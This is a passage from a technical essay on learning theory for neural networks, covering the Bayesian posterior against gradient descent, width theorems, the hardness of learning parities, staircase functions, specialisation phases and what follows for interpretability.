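The proof has to connect narrow networks with wide ones in both directions. To go from narrow to wide, it uses cloning, which takes a network with W neurons per layer that computes the target and replaces each neuron with m copies, giving width N = Wm. In the hidden layers, each weight between two neurons becomes an m × m block of equal weights, each equal to the original weight divided by √m. Under the scaling that Vaintrob and Hänni use, this division exactly offsets the change in width, so the wide network computes the same function.

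Exact copies have prior probability zero, so the proof allows a small tolerance. Each neuron then has to meet only about d + W + 1 constraints, on its incoming weights from the input, its average weight from each group of copies, and its output weight. Its other weights are free, because they affect the neuron only through differences within a group of copies, which are tiny. For the 10-bit parity with one hidden layer, each neuron has 50 incoming weights and one output weight to fix. At a tolerance of 0.01, this lowers the log prior probability by roughly 51 × ln 100 ≈ 235 nats per neuron, plus more for any unusually large weights. The reduction per neuron does not depend on the network's width.

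Cloning differs from the construction of Buzaglo and colleagues, in which the wide network contains one copy of the narrow one and the other neurons are switched off. Under mean-field scaling, a single neuron contributes only 1/N of the output, so its output weight would have to grow in proportion to N. Under a Gaussian prior, weights that large would reduce the log prior probability by about N² nats, whereas cloning reduces it by about N.

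We can turn a wide network into a narrow one by subsampling its neurons. With one hidden layer, the output of an infinitely wide network is an average over a distribution of neurons, so a random sample of neurons should give nearly the same function. Suppose each neuron contributes between −1 and 1 and the input has 50 bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over n₀ sampled neurons is off by more than 0.1 at a given input with probability at most 2e^(−0.005n₀). Summing this bound over all 2⁵⁰ inputs shows that just under 8,000 neurons are enough to be 99% sure that the error is below 0.1 on every input.

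Deeper networks are harder to shrink because each neuron takes its input from infinitely many others. Vaintrob and Hänni use the kernel of each layer, whose eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ directions have an eigenvalue of λ or more. In these "active" directions, the small network reproduces what the neurons have learned. In the remaining "lazy" directions, it replaces their learned values with fresh random noise from the prior, which changes the output by an amount proportional to √λ. With λ = 0.0001, for example, there are at most 10,000 active directions, and √λ is 0.01.

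Subsampling explains why posterior samples generalise. If the reduced entropy is small, the function learned at infinite width is close, at every input, to one computed by a network of polynomial size. Up to small differences, there are few enough such networks that, with polynomially many examples, training error reliably estimates test error for all of them at once. This guarantee therefore also applies to the function learned at infinite width.

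The theorem also requires the converse, that successful learning implies a small reduced entropy. A network with about n hidden units can memorise any n labels, and wide networks can do the same by cloning, with a reduced entropy polynomial in n. The posterior therefore cannot differ from the prior by more than this amount per neuron. If posterior samples compute the target with a fixed probability, the prior must give accurate networks a probability of at least e^(−N × polynomial).

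### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies to inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of d bits and to bounded activation functions with limited slope, which excludes ReLU. It compares infinite width with polynomial width, and general finite widths in between are left to later work. The temperature has to fall in proportion to 1/N, as is usual under mean-field scaling.

Depth is the main practical limitation. Small errors from subsampling grow by a polynomial factor at each layer, so the exponents in the bounds increase with depth. If each layer added 3 to the exponent, the bound for d = 50 would be 125,000 with one layer and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with three. The three-layer bound exceeds the number of possible inputs, so the guarantee would be vacuous. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that their constants are practical, or that training algorithms find the posterior.

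### How much data feature learning needs

The width theorem distinguishes polynomial from exponential scaling but does not predict how many examples a particular network needs. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, propose a rougher method that does, starting from a lower bound on the amount of data required.

Call a network good if its output is strongly aligned with the target, and let p be the prior probability of good networks. The likelihood is at most 1, so after n examples the posterior probability of good networks is at most p/Z, where Z is the evidence. If k is the mean squared error of random networks on the training data and σ² is the label noise, Z is at least exp(−nk/2σ²). Good networks can therefore dominate the posterior only if

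n ≥ (2σ²/k) log(1/p), approximately.

With σ² = k = 1 and p = e^(−500), this requires about 1,000 examples. Under mean-field scaling, where σ² shrinks as 1/N, the width cancels and log(1/p) becomes an improbability per neuron, much like reduced entropy. But Rubin and colleagues warn that the bound can become vacuous with very little noise or under mean-field scaling, because networks may fit the training data without learning the target.

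They estimate log(1/p) by finding the most probable way for a random network to perform well. In each layer, the neurons can keep their prior distribution or vary more strongly along one useful direction, or some of them can specialise in one feature. The most probable combination of these options across layers predicts both the number of examples needed and the form that feature learning takes.

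Their main example has two hidden layers and a cubic target that depends on one direction of a d-dimensional input. If neither layer learns features, the cost is about d³. Alternatively, M neurons in the second hidden layer can specialise. Each of them costs about d, and producing the right output from M specialised neurons out of N costs about N/M, for a total of

Md + N/M.

This is lowest at M = √(N/d). For d = 100 and N = 900, ignoring constants, its value is 600 with three specialised neurons, compared with a million without feature learning. Under standard scaling, the value without feature learning becomes the lower one only when N exceeds about d⁵, or ten billion neurons for d = 100. A sufficiently wide network therefore learns no features under standard scaling, but the width required may be far beyond what is practical.

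In a third option, some first-layer neurons specialise and the whole second layer aligns weakly with the target. The penalty for this option is about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3), where N₁ and N₂ are the widths of the two layers. This penalty grows with N₁, while the penalty for specialising in the second layer does not, so widening the first layer should shift specialisation from the first layer to the second. Networks sampled with Langevin dynamics showed this shift. When both widths grew in proportion to d, so did the number of examples needed, as predicted. For an attention layer with a cubic target, the number of examples needed grew as the square root of the length of the text.

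The method ignores constant factors, and its rules for how features pass from one layer to the next are heuristic. It describes how much data the posterior needs, but not how long a sampler or a training run takes to use that data.

### Parities and staircases under gradient descent

Gradient descent on squared loss has difficulty learning parities for much the same reason as a fixed kernel. The labels affect the gradient only through averages of y·g(x), where g depends on the current network. If g has a mean square of 1, its squared correlations with all the parities sum to at most 1. There are about 10 billion ways to choose the 10 bits of a parity from 50, so g's typical correlation with one of these parities is at most about 0.00001. Sampling noise in an average over n examples is about 1/√n, so detecting such a weak signal takes about 10 billion examples.

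This argument shows that any given method fails on most parities, but one could design a method to succeed on a particular one. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, training by gradient descent with small perturbations fails on every fixed parity above some minimal size, including the parity of all the bits. The posterior in the width theorem can learn the parity of all the bits from polynomially many examples, although the theorem requires bounded activations instead of ReLU.

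Parities are hard to learn with gradients, but not with every efficient method. Without label noise, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 that constrains which bits matter, and a computer can solve 50 or 60 such equations almost instantly.

*Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) proves that gradient descent can learn a parity of k bits from on the order of d^k examples. The required network width depends on k but not on d, whereas a fixed kernel needs a number of dimensions that grows as a power of d. However, for k = 10 the guarantee still requires an impractical amount of data.

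Structure in the inputs can make the same functions much easier to learn. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can learn sparse parities with a network of polynomial size when half of the examples come from a distribution that reveals which bits are relevant. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) reports that, on the same data, a kernel method of polynomial size has a hinge loss of at least 1/3, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that input structure is important by proving a lower bound for learning without it.

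Gradient descent can also beat kernels when the inputs have no special structure. Suppose a single neuron with an unknown direction labels d-dimensional inputs. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) reports that gradient descent learns this neuron from about d log d examples. A kernel that treats all directions alike learns only the linear part of the neuron's response when it has well over d examples but far fewer than d².

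Structure in the target can help as well. Consider the function

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀.

The last term is a 10-bit parity, but each term adds only one bit to the term before it. x₁ clearly correlates with the label, so gradient descent finds it first. Once some neurons respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives a clear signal for x₂, and so on. Functions with this property are called staircases. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz showed in 2022 that a version of this property is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network with mean-field scaling to learn a function of a few bits using SGD, when the number of examples is proportional to d.

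The lower steps don't help a fixed symmetric kernel, because the space of functions available to it does not depend on the labels, so it still needs billions of examples to learn the last term. The posterior doesn't need a staircase, because it assigns relative weights to complete solutions without finding them in parts. Isolated parities are therefore an extreme case of the indivisible solutions that Vaintrob and Rimsky had in mind when they argued that training favors low-hanging fruit.

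### States in which algorithms get stuck

Parities have a special algebraic structure, so the same gap may not appear for more ordinary targets. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies targets produced by a random teacher network with one hidden layer. The student has the same architecture and uses the correct prior and noise level, so its posterior-averaged prediction is the best possible on average. The number of hidden units is proportional to d, and the numbers of weights and examples are proportional to d².

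The theory splits the teacher's function into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. For d = 150, a general linear function has 150 coefficients, a quadratic one about 11,000, and a cubic one about 574,000. Since d² is 22,500, a few times d² examples are enough to determine the linear and quadratic parts directly, but not the cubic part. The student can learn the higher-order parts only by finding the 11,250 weights of the teacher's 75 hidden units, which determine all of those parts.

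This produces two phases. With little data, posterior samples learn the linear and quadratic parts, and the higher-order parts act as noise. Above a critical number of examples, the student's neurons specialise, meaning that each one aligns with a single teacher neuron, and the error falls. Neurons with large output weights specialise first because they affect the labels most. If the activation is an odd function such as tanh, there is no quadratic part to learn, so the error stays flat until specialisation begins and then drops suddenly.

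But algorithms often fail to reach the specialised state even when it dominates the posterior. In ReLU networks whose output weights were all equal, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found the specialised state when it started at the teacher's weights, but stayed in the unspecialised state when it started from random weights. Adam's final error, halved to make it comparable with a posterior average, was also close to that of the unspecialised state. With weights restricted to +1 and −1, a standard sampler found the specialised state only when it started near the teacher's weights.

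For a target with tanh units and equal output weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached the specialised state from random weights, while Adam's error was more than twice that of a posterior sample. When Adam or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found specialised solutions for targets with discrete output weights, the time they needed grew exponentially with d. When the output weights were Gaussian, the evidence was inconclusive.

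In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to deeper networks, where specialisation spreads from the first layers to the later ones and deeper targets need more data. They argue that for many targets the time specialisation takes is proportional to e^(cd), for some constant c between 0 and 1. If c were 0.05, doubling d from 100 to 200 would make specialisation take about 150 times as long.

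This evidence is experimental and does not prove that no fast algorithm exists. Barbier and colleagues tested four algorithms on networks with at most two hidden layers. One of them combines message passing with a spectral method. It runs in polynomial time and reaches the accuracy of the unspecialised state, but its design prevents it from specialising. It is not known whether any polynomial-time method can do better on the hard targets.

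### A relation that holds in only one direction

The width theorem connects training to the posterior in one direction, from what SGD learns to what the posterior can learn. Suppose SGD finds a network that computes a target accurately, and the network has polynomial width, fixed depth, bounded activations and weights of polynomial size. That network satisfies the theorem's third statement, so sampling from the posterior can learn the same target from polynomially many examples. The posterior may need more examples than SGD did, because the theorem guarantees only that the number is polynomial.

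The posterior can almost certainly learn some functions that efficient training cannot. In cryptography, a pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient method can distinguish it from a random function. In the 1990s, Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidates that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute, using gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. A neural network with steep, bounded activations can imitate such gates. So for every key, a small network computes the function, and by the theorem the posterior can learn it from polynomially many examples.

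No efficient training method can do the same. A method that could predict the function on new inputs without knowing the key could also distinguish the function from a random one. This applies to any polynomial-time method, including SGD, Adam, and samplers such as Langevin dynamics. At polynomial width, a polynomial-time sampler for the posterior would be an efficient learner, so sampling must take longer than polynomial time for these targets.

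This conclusion is inferred from the width theorem and a cryptographic assumption, so it is only as secure as that assumption. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Naor and Reingold's candidates rely on the difficulty of factoring and related problems, which a large quantum computer could solve. Later candidates rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A fast algorithm for one of these problems would rule out the candidates based on it but not necessarily the others. The result for gradient descent on parities needs no such assumption but covers a much narrower class of methods.

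### Consequences for interpreting networks

A researcher who calculates the posterior for a task may find a mechanism that no training run would form. This did not happen with modular addition, where trained networks and the posterior calculation both used trigonometric identities. But for a large isolated parity, posterior samples would compute the right answer, while a network trained by gradient descent might have learned nothing that generalises. An explanation of the samples would then describe a mechanism that the trained network lacks.

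In the other direction, posterior samples can learn to compute any target that a trained network computes, but the theorem does not guarantee that they use the same mechanism. A wide network can contain a narrow network's mechanism, because cloning preserves it, but other mechanisms for the same target may have a lower penalty per neuron and dominate the posterior.

The posterior's equations may still be useful on hard targets because they also describe the stuck states. In the work of Barbier and colleagues, these equations have several solutions. One describes the state that dominates the posterior, and others describe states where a sampler can stay for a very long time. On hard targets, the solution without specialisation predicted the errors of samplers that started from random weights, and roughly predicted Adam's. To understand a trained network, researchers may therefore need to examine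 these other solutions and check by experiment which one describes the state that training reaches.
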